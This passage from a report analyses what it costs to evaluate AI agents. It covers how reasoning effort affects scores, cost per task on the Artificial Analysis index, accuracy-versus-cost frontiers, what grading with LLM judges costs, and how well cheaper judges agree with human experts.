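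Reasoning effort has a less predictable effect. HAL tested four models at two effort levels each, across 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The paper's abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36 combinations. These are mostly single runs, so chance could account for some of the losses and some of the gains.

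The leaderboard has several pairs of entries that differ only in effort. The pairs below appear among the top three agents for their benchmark, so they aren't a representative sample.

| Model and benchmark | Lower effort | Higher effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini on USACO (programming contests) | 53.1% for $25 | 64.8% for $77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified Mini | 68.0% for $506 | 72.0% for $464 |
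| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on GAIA | 74.5% for $178 | 70.9% for $180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web | 40.0% for $1,577 | 39.3% for $1,610 |

The higher reasoning setting tripled the cost of running o4-mini and raised its score by almost 12 points, but barely changed either for the Claude models. One reason may be that "high" in HAL gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is few compared with the input of a long agent attempt. The four-point gain on SWE-bench Verified Mini is two tasks out of 50.

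HAL's finding is therefore weak evidence about current models, whose effort settings cover a much wider range. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in October that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much. The gap in scores also depends on the tasks. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap between the lowest and highest settings grew from 10 points to 20 when Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of the index.

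Running a model at its highest effort level can still be poor value. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels and found that the highest used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest. Moving from the second-highest level to the highest raised the cost per task by $1.04, or 38%, and the score by one point.

### Cost per task in 2026

HAL's models date from 2025, and Princeton has stopped adding new ones. For current models, the best public figures are for cost per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this measure in June, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task, GPT-5.5 cost $0.99, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 and Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25. By July, several cheaper models had come close to the top of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier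 launches in eight days* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04 per task, one point behind Fable 5, and Grok 4.5, at $0.31, six points behind.

The highest costs then rose sharply. The latest is $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is the highest of the 73 models in its comparison group.

| Published in 2026 | Most expensive Claude Fable model | OpenAI's top model |
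| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 June | Fable 5: $3.25 | GPT-5.5: $0.99 |
| 17 July | Fable 5: $2.75 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $1.04 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1: $3.76 | |
| 9 September | Fable 5.1: $7.63 | GPT-6 Astra: $3.26 |
| 27 October | Fable 5.1: $13.04 | GPT-6 Astra: $6.24 |
| November | Fable 5.2: $26.54 | |

These costs per task are comparable only within the same version of the index. Fable 5.1 appears three times, and its cost per task more than triples, from $3.76 to $13.04, because the index changed. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a version that includes AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through multi-week projects with thousands of source files. In October, it added two more agent benchmarks, one for coding and one for scientific research, and dropped several older tests.

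The definition has changed as well. In June, Artificial Analysis divided the total cost of running the index by the total number of tasks. It now works out the cost per task for each benchmark separately, and then averages those costs using each benchmark's weight in the index. If C is the cost of running a benchmark, N its number of tasks and w its weight, the two definitions are

plain average = (C₁ + C₂ + …) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + …)

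weighted average = w₁ × C₁/N₁ + w₂ × C₂/N₂ + …

The weighted average can be very different from the plain average, because the benchmarks with the most tasks tend to have the cheapest tasks. The current index includes HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions and a weight of 10%, and Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 agent tasks and a weight of 15%. If these were the only two benchmarks, and each question cost $0.05 and each agent task $10, the plain average would be $750 ÷ 1,070, or $0.70. The weighted average would be 0.4 × $0.05 + 0.6 × $10, or $6.02.

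The change seems to have happened between June and September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GLM-5.2*, which uses version 4.1.1 of the index, already describes the cost as a weighted average. The change may partly explain why Fable 5's cost went from $3.25 in June to $2.75 in July and $3.14 at the start of September.

The weighted average is a reasonable way to compare models, since it matches how the score is calculated. It's less useful for planning a budget, because multiplying it by the number of tasks no longer gives the total cost. The token counts give a better estimate of that total. Running the index on Fable 5.2 took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. At $40 per million, the output cost about $11,000. If every input token had been a cache read at $0.20 per million, the input would have added $5,660, for a total of about $16,700. If 96% of the input had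 been cache reads and the rest cache writes, the total would have been about $27,800. These estimates are roughly four to seven times the $4,000 or so that an earlier set of tests cost for Opus 4.8.

The available figures allow only a rough estimate of GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's for input and output and 60% below for cached input, but its text doesn't give a dollar cost per task. If GPT-6.2 Astra used the same number of tokens as GPT-6 Astra, the cost would fall from $6.24 to between $2.50 and $5.00. The same article reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of its cost per task, which would be a little under $1.

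### When a lower price means a higher bill

Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the index, 20% more than Fable 5's $3.14. Artificial Analysis attributes the rise to Fable 5.1 writing about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Its cheaper cache reads still saved about $1.40 per task. In the earlier worked example, which held the number of tokens fixed, they cut the cost of an attempt by 39%. Fable 5.1 also scored four points higher on the index than Fable 5.

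The next release appears to have repeated the pattern on a larger scale. Anthropic cut all four prices by a fifth for Fable 5.2, but the cost per task more than doubled, from $13.04 to $26.54. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the index had a minor revision in between. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a lower cost for the older model, $10.85 per task, which would make the increase larger. It also lists 110 million output tokens for that model, compared with 275 million for Fable 5.2.

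Lower token use can partly offset higher token prices. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost only about 60% more per task on the Intelligence Index because it used fewer tokens. On the company's separate index of coding agents, it used a third as many tokens as Sol and cost about 15% more.

The September comparison between Astra and Fable 5.1 comes close to a controlled test. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and both scored 53. Fable 5.1 had cheaper cache reads, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost $7.63 per task and used 78,000 output tokens, while Astra cost $3.26 and used 27,000. At $50 per million, the output alone would come to $3.90 for Fable 5.1 and $1.35 for Astra. An evaluator who budgeted the same amount for both because their list prices matched would have been off by more than a factor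 of two.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

The case for reporting cost alongside accuracy goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor and others at Princeton. An agent can often raise its score by spending more, for example by trying a problem several times and keeping the answer that passes its own checks. If a leaderboard shows only accuracy, a developer who does this can appear to have built a better agent. The paper found that simple baseline agents did at least as well as three elaborate designs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and cost a fiftieth as much.

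The paper also showed that developers could lower cost deliberately. DSPy, a tool for optimising prompts, normally adds up to eight worked examples to each prompt, which the model must process on every call. The researchers modified DSPy to optimise cost as well as accuracy, letting the number of examples vary. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, this cut cost considerably and kept accuracy about the same, averaged over five runs.

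HAL turned the argument into a standard chart that plots each agent's accuracy against its cost. A line called the Pareto frontier connects the agents that offer the best accuracy for their cost. The line also accounts for mixtures of agents. If one agent scores 30% for $10 and another scores 50% for $110, choosing between them at random for each task gives an expected score of 40% for $60. A third agent that scores 35% for $60 is therefore below the line, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

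By that standard, most of the expensive agents were bad value. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a given benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, reached the frontier on seven, though often at the low-accuracy end. The Hugging Face article cites a similar result from CLEAR, a 2025 study of six agents on 300 business tasks. Its most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cheaper ones that performed comparably.

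This reasoning suits a company choosing an agent to deploy, but it works less well for a test of maximum capability. If the question is whether a model can carry out a dangerous task at all, a success that cost $2,000 still counts, even if a cheaper agent scores almost as well. *AI Agents That Matter* partly allows for this. It separates the needs of model developers from those of people building products on models, and warns that benchmarks made for the first group can mislead the second.

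The objection is to ranking by cost, not to publishing it. Readers interested in maximum capability can look at the highest score on the chart and ignore its cost. Publishing the cost is still useful because it shows how hard the evaluators tried and roughly who could afford to do the same. A low score after $5 of spending is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score after $500.

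Dollar costs also go out of date. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after its release, which changed the model's position on cost charts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also plotted accuracy against tokens. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier for only one. Token counts don't depend on prices, but a token from a very large model counts the same as one from a small model. The leaderboard for *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific research agents, recalculates every submission's cost from logged usage by a method that doesn't change over time, so that a later price cut doesn't favour later entries.

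Costs also vary by chance from run to run, which can't be seen from a single plotted point. *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the causes of events in time-series data, plots the mean of five repeats with error bars for both accuracy and cost. Few projects reported costs in this much detail when HAL appeared. Of the six other leaderboards and frameworks examined in the HAL paper, only one gave full cost comparisons.

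### Benchmarks where hardware sets a minimum

Cheaper tokens lower only part of the cost of an evaluation in which the agent has to train models. In the MLE-bench run described earlier, o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. At current list prices, without caching, those tokens would cost $1,620 on Fable 5.2 and about $20 on GPT-6 Luna. The 1,800 GPU-hours would still cost $2,700, so even a nearly free model would cut the original bill only by about half. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that testing six models three times each would cost close to $100,000.

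METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks, each with a limit of 8 hours on one to six H100s, a type of data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. One attempt at every task would take 56 H100-hours if each used one GPU and 336 if each used six, so the true figure lies in between. At $2.50 per H100-hour, the range is $140 to $840. ResearchGym, in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning research, limits each attempt to $10 of model usage and 24 hours on a GPU. Three attempts at each of its five tasks take up to 360 GPU-hours. The full evaluation costs an estimated $540 to $1,260, of which model usage accounts for at most $150.

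## What grading costs and how the judge changes the total

Grading adds to the costs above. The amount depends mainly on how many times a judge reads each output, how much text it reads each time, and the judge's price per token. The methods below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | Judge calls per attempt | What each call has to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmed tests | None | Nothing |
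| Comparison with a reference answer | One | Question, answer and reference |
| Rubric | Up to one per criterion, or more if the judge is an agent | Task, output and criterion, sometimes source files |
| Pairwise comparison | One per comparison | Task and two outputs, often source files |
| Panel of judges | Any of the above, times the number of judges | The same |
| Human experts | None, but often hours of work | Everything relevant |

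Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses programmed tests to grade agents on 66 command-line tasks. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test, and the evaluator's only grading cost is the container that runs the tests. AutomationBench-AA has agents work across simulated business apps, then uses code to check the apps' final state.

A judge with a reference answer can grade free text in one short call, so HLE-Diamond, an exam with 1,000 questions from many academic fields, needs 1,000 grading calls per model. Images make the calls longer, so for a benchmark on scientific images, Artificial Analysis first sends its judge only the text. It adds the images in a second call if the judge can't compare the answers without them.

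Grading with a rubric takes more model calls. The spreadsheet benchmark by Garre and colleagues has 791 criteria for 70 tasks, or about 11 per task. Its judge can open the workbook to check them, so one criterion may take several calls. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, has 44 to 90 criteria per task. One of its judge prompts covers several criteria in one call, so the judge doesn't have to reread the same legal documents for each one.

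In pairwise comparison, a judge decides which of two outputs is better. In GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, the judge receives the task, all its reference files and everything both models submitted, with documents provided as both text and images. The original benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), relied mainly on human experts for these comparisons, but it also offers an automated grading service for a public set of 220 tasks.

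The order in the table isn't strict. A panel of three small judges can cost far less than one frontier judge.

### The formula, worked on GDP.pdf

For a judge that checks one criterion per call, the cost is

grading cost = attempts × criteria per attempt × judges per criterion × cost per call

cost per call = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

*GDP.pdf* (2026) introduced a benchmark of professional questions about long documents, in which an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. Artificial Analysis runs 100 of these tasks, which have 1,275 criteria in total, five times each. Each judge call contains the task prompt, the answer and one criterion, so grading one model takes 6,375 calls.

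Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the judge's token counts. The costs below assume 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call, without caching.

| Judge | Input price | Output price | Grading cost per tested model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $7.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna before 30 July 2026 | about $1 | about $6 | about $38 |
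| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $280 |

Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge. The model's current price comes from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, and its earlier price is an estimate based on the roughly 80% cut reported in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The cut alone would have reduced the grading bill by about $30 per model. Astra costs 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for the same tokens.

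The cost of grading also depends on how many tokens the judge uses. Artificial Analysis runs GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort, and if the model wrote 1,500 tokens per call instead of 500, grading would cost about $15. Giving the judge the source document would add much more, because the documents average 46 pages. At an assumed 500 tokens of text per page, each call would have another 23,000 input tokens, and grading would cost about $37 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $1,450 with Astra.

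Judges can use discounts that don't suit agents. No verdict depends on another, so an evaluator can submit all the calls as a batch at half price, which would reduce Astra's $280 to $140. Caching also helps if the prompt puts the criterion last, because everything before it is the same for every criterion of an attempt. If 2,800 of the 3,000 input tokens are shared, caching alone would cut Astra's bill to about $158. Most of the remaining cost is for output, which caching doesn't affect.

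An evaluator who only wants the pass rate could save more by stopping at the first failed criterion. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* is 33.4%, so the best model fails at least one criterion in about two thirds of its attempts. But Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria that each model meets, which requires grading every criterion.

### PaperBench, where the judge could triple the bill

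The judge's price matters more when outputs are long. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubrics, which the researchers wrote with the papers' original authors, have 8,316 criteria in total, an average of 416 per paper, with a range of 69 to 1,963.

For each criterion, the judge receives the paper, the criterion, some of the surrounding rubric and the relevant files from the agent's submission. If the files don't all fit, it ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ones. Grading one paper takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, or roughly 120,000 and 4,800 per criterion. The input is about 40 times the figure used in the GDP.pdf example.

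A 12-hour attempt by an agent using OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 in tokens, so 20 attempts cost about $8,000. The table adds the cost of grading at 2025 prices.

| Judge | Grading per paper | Grading for 20 papers | Total | Grading's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | $8 | $160 | $8,160 | 2% |
| o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 | $9,320 | 14% |
| o1-mini | $72 | $1,440 | $9,440 | 15% |
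| GPT-4o | $120 | $2,400 | $10,400 | 23% |
| o1 | $830 | $16,600 | $24,600 | 67% |
| Human expert | $1,200 | $24,000 | $32,000 | 75% |

Replacing o3-mini with o1 as the judge would have raised the total from about $9,300 to $24,600 without changing anything the agent did. The researchers used o3-mini because o1 was barely more accurate. The figure for human grading assumes 12 hours of work per paper at $100 an hour. That figure may be too low, because experts took tens of hours per paper in early trials. Twelve hours of GPU time on each paper would add only $360 in total, at the $1.50 an hour that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes.

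Grading would make up a larger share of the total cost for a cheaper agent. Most of the other models often stopped well before the time limit, which saved on inference but would have saved much less on grading, because the judge still reads the whole paper for every criterion. Tracking an agent's progress also multiplies the grading. For a 36-hour run of o1, the researchers graded five snapshots of each attempt, taken at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours.

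At current list prices and without caching, grading a paper with the same token counts would cost $6 with GPT-6 Luna as the judge and $480 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same base prices as GPT-6 Luna, but it could cost up to $30 per paper because many of the prompts would probably exceed 100,000 tokens, above which Anthropic charges five times as much.

Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev. The agent writes code but doesn't need to run the experiments, and the judge checks only whether the code looks correct. This removes the need for GPUs and cuts the cost of grading by about 85%, to $10 per paper. The researchers expected attempts to take half as long, which would bring the cost of a full run to about $4,200.

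Code-Dev does not measure whether the code runs or whether its results match the paper's, which were the parts agents found hardest. On the full benchmark, the o1 agent earned 43.3% of the available credit for writing code, 4.5% for running it and 0.0% for matching results. The agent's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so Code-Dev is a poor substitute for the full test. The researchers recommend it only as a preliminary, noisy indication.

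They also tried a cheaper way of grading the full benchmark. Each rubric is a tree, with broad goals that branch into narrower criteria. The judge gave one partial-credit score to each branch below a certain level instead of grading every criterion at the ends of the branches. This cut the cost of grading one test submission tenfold and changed its score only slightly. The method was experimental, though, and gave unsatisfactory results in some other cases.

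### How Artificial Analysis limits its judging bill

The current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, combines nine benchmarks. The company reserves expensive judges for one of them.

| Benchmark | Weight | Attempts per model | Grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 210 | Programmed tests |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 198 | Programmed tests |
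| CritPt v2 | 10% | 350 | Benchmark authors' server |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Programmed checks |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna, reference answer |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna, reference answer |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 500 | GPT-5.6 Luna, rubric |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 396 | Programmed tests, and a rubric with GPT-6 Luna |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | Frontier models, rubric and pairwise |

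About 40% of the index, by weight, has no language-model judge in its published description. CritPt, the set of physics problems, is the least certain part of that figure. Artificial Analysis sends the answers to a server that the benchmark's authors run, and its description doesn't explain how the server grades them. The server probably uses code, because the answers are numbers, formulas and Python functions, and the company's notes on the first version mention test cases for the functions. If it uses a language model, the share without one falls to 30%.

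The two small Luna models grade another 45% of the index. Grading AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf takes 10,375 calls to GPT-5.6 Luna per tested model. Those calls cost about $12, assuming the same number of tokens per call as before. By comparison, we estimated earlier that running Fable 5.2 on the whole index cost at least $16,700.

AA-Briefcase, which consists of multi-week business projects, is the only part that uses frontier judges. Its rubric panel consists of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but only one of them grades each criterion. If the three cost about the same, this reduces the grading bill by two thirds compared with having all three grade every criterion. Each criterion has the same judge for every tested model, so no model can score higher on it by getting a more lenient judge, but each verdict depends on one judge's opinion.

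Artificial Analysis also limits what the rubric judges read, giving them the files the agent submitted but not the thousands of source files it worked from. A judge can therefore check that a citation is present and specific, but not that the source supports it.

The company does use a full panel for Harvey LAB-AA, which isn't part of the index. Its main score depends on the share of judges that mark an attempt as meeting every criterion, so each judge must grade the entire rubric. With 120 tasks, a typical rubric of 55 criteria and three judges, this requires about 19,800 verdicts per tested model. A separate check for invented facts adds more calls, because one judge lists possible false statements and another compares each with the source documents.

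### Why pairwise grading grows with the number of models

To grade a new model with a rubric, an evaluator needs only that model's outputs. Pairwise comparison also needs opponents, so the amount of work depends on how many models are already on the leaderboard. If each of M models meets every other model once on each of T tasks, the number of comparisons is

T × M(M − 1)/2

Comparing every pair of models once on each of GDPval-AA's 220 tasks would take 9,900 comparisons for 10 models and 578,160 for the 73 models in Artificial Analysis's cost comparison. A 74th model would add 16,060.

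Artificial Analysis avoids most of these comparisons by sampling. It turns the results into Elo ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses, so two models can be ranked without being compared directly. It first compares a new model with a varied set of others, then mostly with models that have similar ratings, because a result is more informative when it's hard to predict. If each new model gets a fixed number of comparisons, the total grows in proportion to the number of models instead of its square. But closely matched models need more comparisons to separate them, so a leaderboard with many of them may need more per model.

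Some comparisons need no judge. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis converts rubric scores into simulated matches by checking which model scored higher. Other design choices add judge calls. In Code2Video-AA, models write code for short videos, and a Gemini 4 Argon judge compares two videos on five qualities. The judge answers on all five in every call, but Artificial Analysis makes a separate call for each quality and counts only the answer for that quality. Counting all five answers would yield the same number of verdicts from a fifth of the calls.

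### What published costs leave out

Published costs don't always include grading. ShellBench's costs exclude it. Artificial Analysis' figures for GDP.pdf cover only the tested model's calls, so they leave out the judge, the preparation of the PDFs and the software that extracts text from page images.

Leaving out a cheap judge changes the total little when the model being tested is expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, reading the documents' text over 500 attempts would cost about $92, compared with $7.65 for the judge, under the earlier assumption of 500 tokens per page. The page images and the answers would add to the $92.

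For the cheapest models, grading may account for most of the total cost. Artificial Analysis lists a GDP.pdf cost of $0.00 per task for K2 Horizon, Command A+ and Gemma 4 31B, which means the unrounded cost is less than half a cent. Even if that covers only one attempt at each task, all 500 attempts cost less than $2.50. Adding $7.65 for grading would more than quadruple the published cost.

Changing judges adds another expense that the cost per run doesn't include. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis made GPT-5.6 Luna the judge for three of its benchmarks. To compare new scores with old ones, an evaluator has to regrade the stored outputs, though it doesn't have to rerun the tested models. For 73 models on GDP.pdf, regrading would cost about $560 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $20,500 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

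### When grading costs more than running the agent

Judging sometimes costs more than running the agent, but the published figures don't support the common claim that it often does. Of the benchmarks described earlier, SCICONVBENCH spent more on judging than on the models it tested, but in PiSAs cheap judges kept grading below half of the total cost. In PaperBench, grading would have cost more than the o1 agent only with o1 or a human expert as the judge.

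The condition for grading to cost more is simple:

judge calls per attempt × cost per call > cost of running the attempt

The table applies it to the 50-turn agent attempt from the earlier worked example, with caching. Assuming again that each judge call uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a call costs 0.12 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.4 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Tested agent | Cost of one attempt | GPT-5.6 Luna calls that cost as much | GPT-6.2 Astra calls that cost as much |
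| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $3.22 | about 2,700 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.65 | about 2,200 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 | about 45 | between 1 and 2 |

Using a small judge to grade a frontier agent on a dozen criteria therefore adds very little to the cost of running the agent. If Astra graded GPT-6 Luna, grading would cost more than running Luna once the rubric had two criteria.

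Longer judge prompts change these numbers considerably. At PaperBench's token counts per criterion, each Astra verdict would cost $1.15 without caching, so grading three criteria would cost more than the whole Fable 5.2 attempt. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, grading would cost more than the attempt after about 90 criteria, fewer than a quarter of the number in an average PaperBench rubric.

Evaluators usually use the same judge for every model they test, so grading costs about the same for each model, while inference costs vary widely. On the same benchmark, grading can be most of the total cost for a small model but a negligible part of it for a frontier model.

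## Whether a cheaper judge gives the same result

Using a small model as the judge can cut the cost of grading to almost nothing. To find out whether the scores stay the same, an evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts with more trusted ones, usually from human experts.

### How evaluators check a judge

People grade a sample of outputs, the judge grades the same sample, and the evaluator measures how well they match. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of verdicts that are the same. It can mislead when most outputs deserve the same verdict. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research, of which only 20.4% were correct. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the truth 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

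κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, including the judge that rejects everything.

The F1 score combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) with recall (the share of true passes that the judge finds). Many studies use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. For leaderboards, evaluators also use rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of the models matches the humans' ranking. A judge that is equally harsh on every model can still rank them correctly.

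Starace and colleagues built a test called JudgeEval to choose the judge for PaperBench. They took partial replications of five machine-learning papers, graded every criterion by hand, and had each candidate judge grade the same criteria.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Grading cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.48 | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.59 | $8 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |
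| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.78 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |

Price was a poor guide to accuracy, although the cheapest judge was much worse than the rest. GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as o3-mini and made more mistakes. The o1 judge cost over 12 times as much as o3-mini and scored one point higher, a difference that could easily be chance with only five papers.

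Even o3-mini got about one verdict in six wrong. PaperBench's score averages hundreds of criteria, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Errors matter more when a benchmark requires an answer to meet every criterion. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, so if a judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an answer met, and its errors were independent, a perfect answer would fail 23% of the time (1 − 0.98¹³).

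Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning in finance and law, two experts graded responses to 101 tasks and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. OpenAI's small o4-mini agreed with them about as well, at 0.603 on average, as did GPT-4.1, at 0.605. The researchers chose o4-mini because it cost less. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535.

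The human grades also need careful interpretation. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), one expert graded 180 outputs on a form that already showed the judge's scores. The paper acknowledges that this probably inflated the agreement between them, and with only one expert, it could not compare that figure with agreement between humans. The expert scored outputs 0.40 points higher than the judge did when the judge gave a 4 or 5, and 1.44 points higher when it gave a 1 or 2. Some of the increase in the gap would appear even if the judge's errors were purely random, because the outputs with the lowest scores include many that the judge scored too low by chance.

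### Judges at different prices

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared over 40 judges on reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Professionals in those fields had written the criteria and marked reports by three models against them. Each judge's overall score is its macro-F1 minus a bias index. To calculate the index, the researchers measured how far the judge scored each model above or below the professionals' marks, then subtracted the lowest figure from the highest. The table shows some of the results, with costs at 2025 prices and no caching.

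| Judge | Macro-F1 | Bias index | Overall | Cost of grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 1.0 | 78.2 | $41.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | 78.7 | 0.5 | 78.2 | $0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 78.4 | 0.3 | 78.1 | $7.92 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 78.3 | 2.3 | 76.0 | $30.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 0.9 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.4 | 1.5 | 74.9 | $2.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 74.0 | 3.1 | 70.9 | $62.64 |
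| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9 | 13.8 | 54.1 | $0.56 |

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b cost $0.70 and tied with the best proprietary judge, which cost $41. The tie slightly overstates the open-weight model's performance, because Wang and colleagues looked at results on the same data before choosing which kinds of criteria would get high effort. With low effort on every criterion, the model scored 76.7 for $0.50, still higher than GPT-5.

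As in JudgeEval, quality falls sharply once the judge is cheap enough. GPT-4.1 mini did almost as well as the full GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 nano scored 21 points lower than mini. Higher reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Several models, including o4-mini and both sizes of gpt-oss, scored best overall at low effort. At higher effort, they generally matched the humans slightly better but treated the three report writers less evenly.

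Cheap judges can also compete with expensive ones at checking citations in AI-written research reports. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had eight judges check 624 citations for whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. On relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 score (0.908), and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 14 times as much, had the lowest (0.700). On support, the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped.

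F1 is a misleading measure for the relevance test. Because 79.3% of the sources were relevant, a judge that accepted every source would have an F1 of 0.885, higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 0.866. Kappa distinguishes the two correctly, with 0.551 for Opus and 0 for the judge that accepts everything. Sonnet's F1 and kappa together imply that it rejected nearly half of the relevant sources and accepted almost no irrelevant ones. This may be due more to a different reading of the criterion than to a lack of ability. The judges disagreed most often over sources that were on the right topic but contradicted the claim.

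GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and Opus 4.6 on support, but both were also on the panel of six models that proposed the correct labels. A human reviewed every label, and GPT-5-mini still led on the relevance cases that the panel disputed and the human settled. Its lead is therefore probably real, though the test may favour both models a little.

### When a small judge is enough

A judge needs less ability when it is given the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this on competition mathematics, where software can establish the true grade. They measured how well each judge's grades agreed with the true ones using Scott's pi, a statistic much like kappa. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it compared answers with a reference answer. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion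 parameters, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

A large judge can even do worse at this kind of matching. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with humans less than GPT-3.5 did on one set of factual questions, although both had the reference answer. They suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with humans (kappa) from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5.

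Harder comparisons need a better judge even when it has a reference answer. Han and colleagues asked for medians, counts and trends across published solar-cell experiments, and computed the correct answers from a database. When given these answers, the judge also had to apply a rule about how close a response must be to count as correct.

| Judge | Reference given? | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy the judge reports (true figure 20.4%) |
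| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.982 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.557 | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.673 | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.087 | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.621 | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.112 | 58.0% | 62.1% |

Both small judges did better with the reference answer than Opus 5.5 did without it. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore gain more by paying someone once to write reference answers than by paying for a frontier judge on every attempt.

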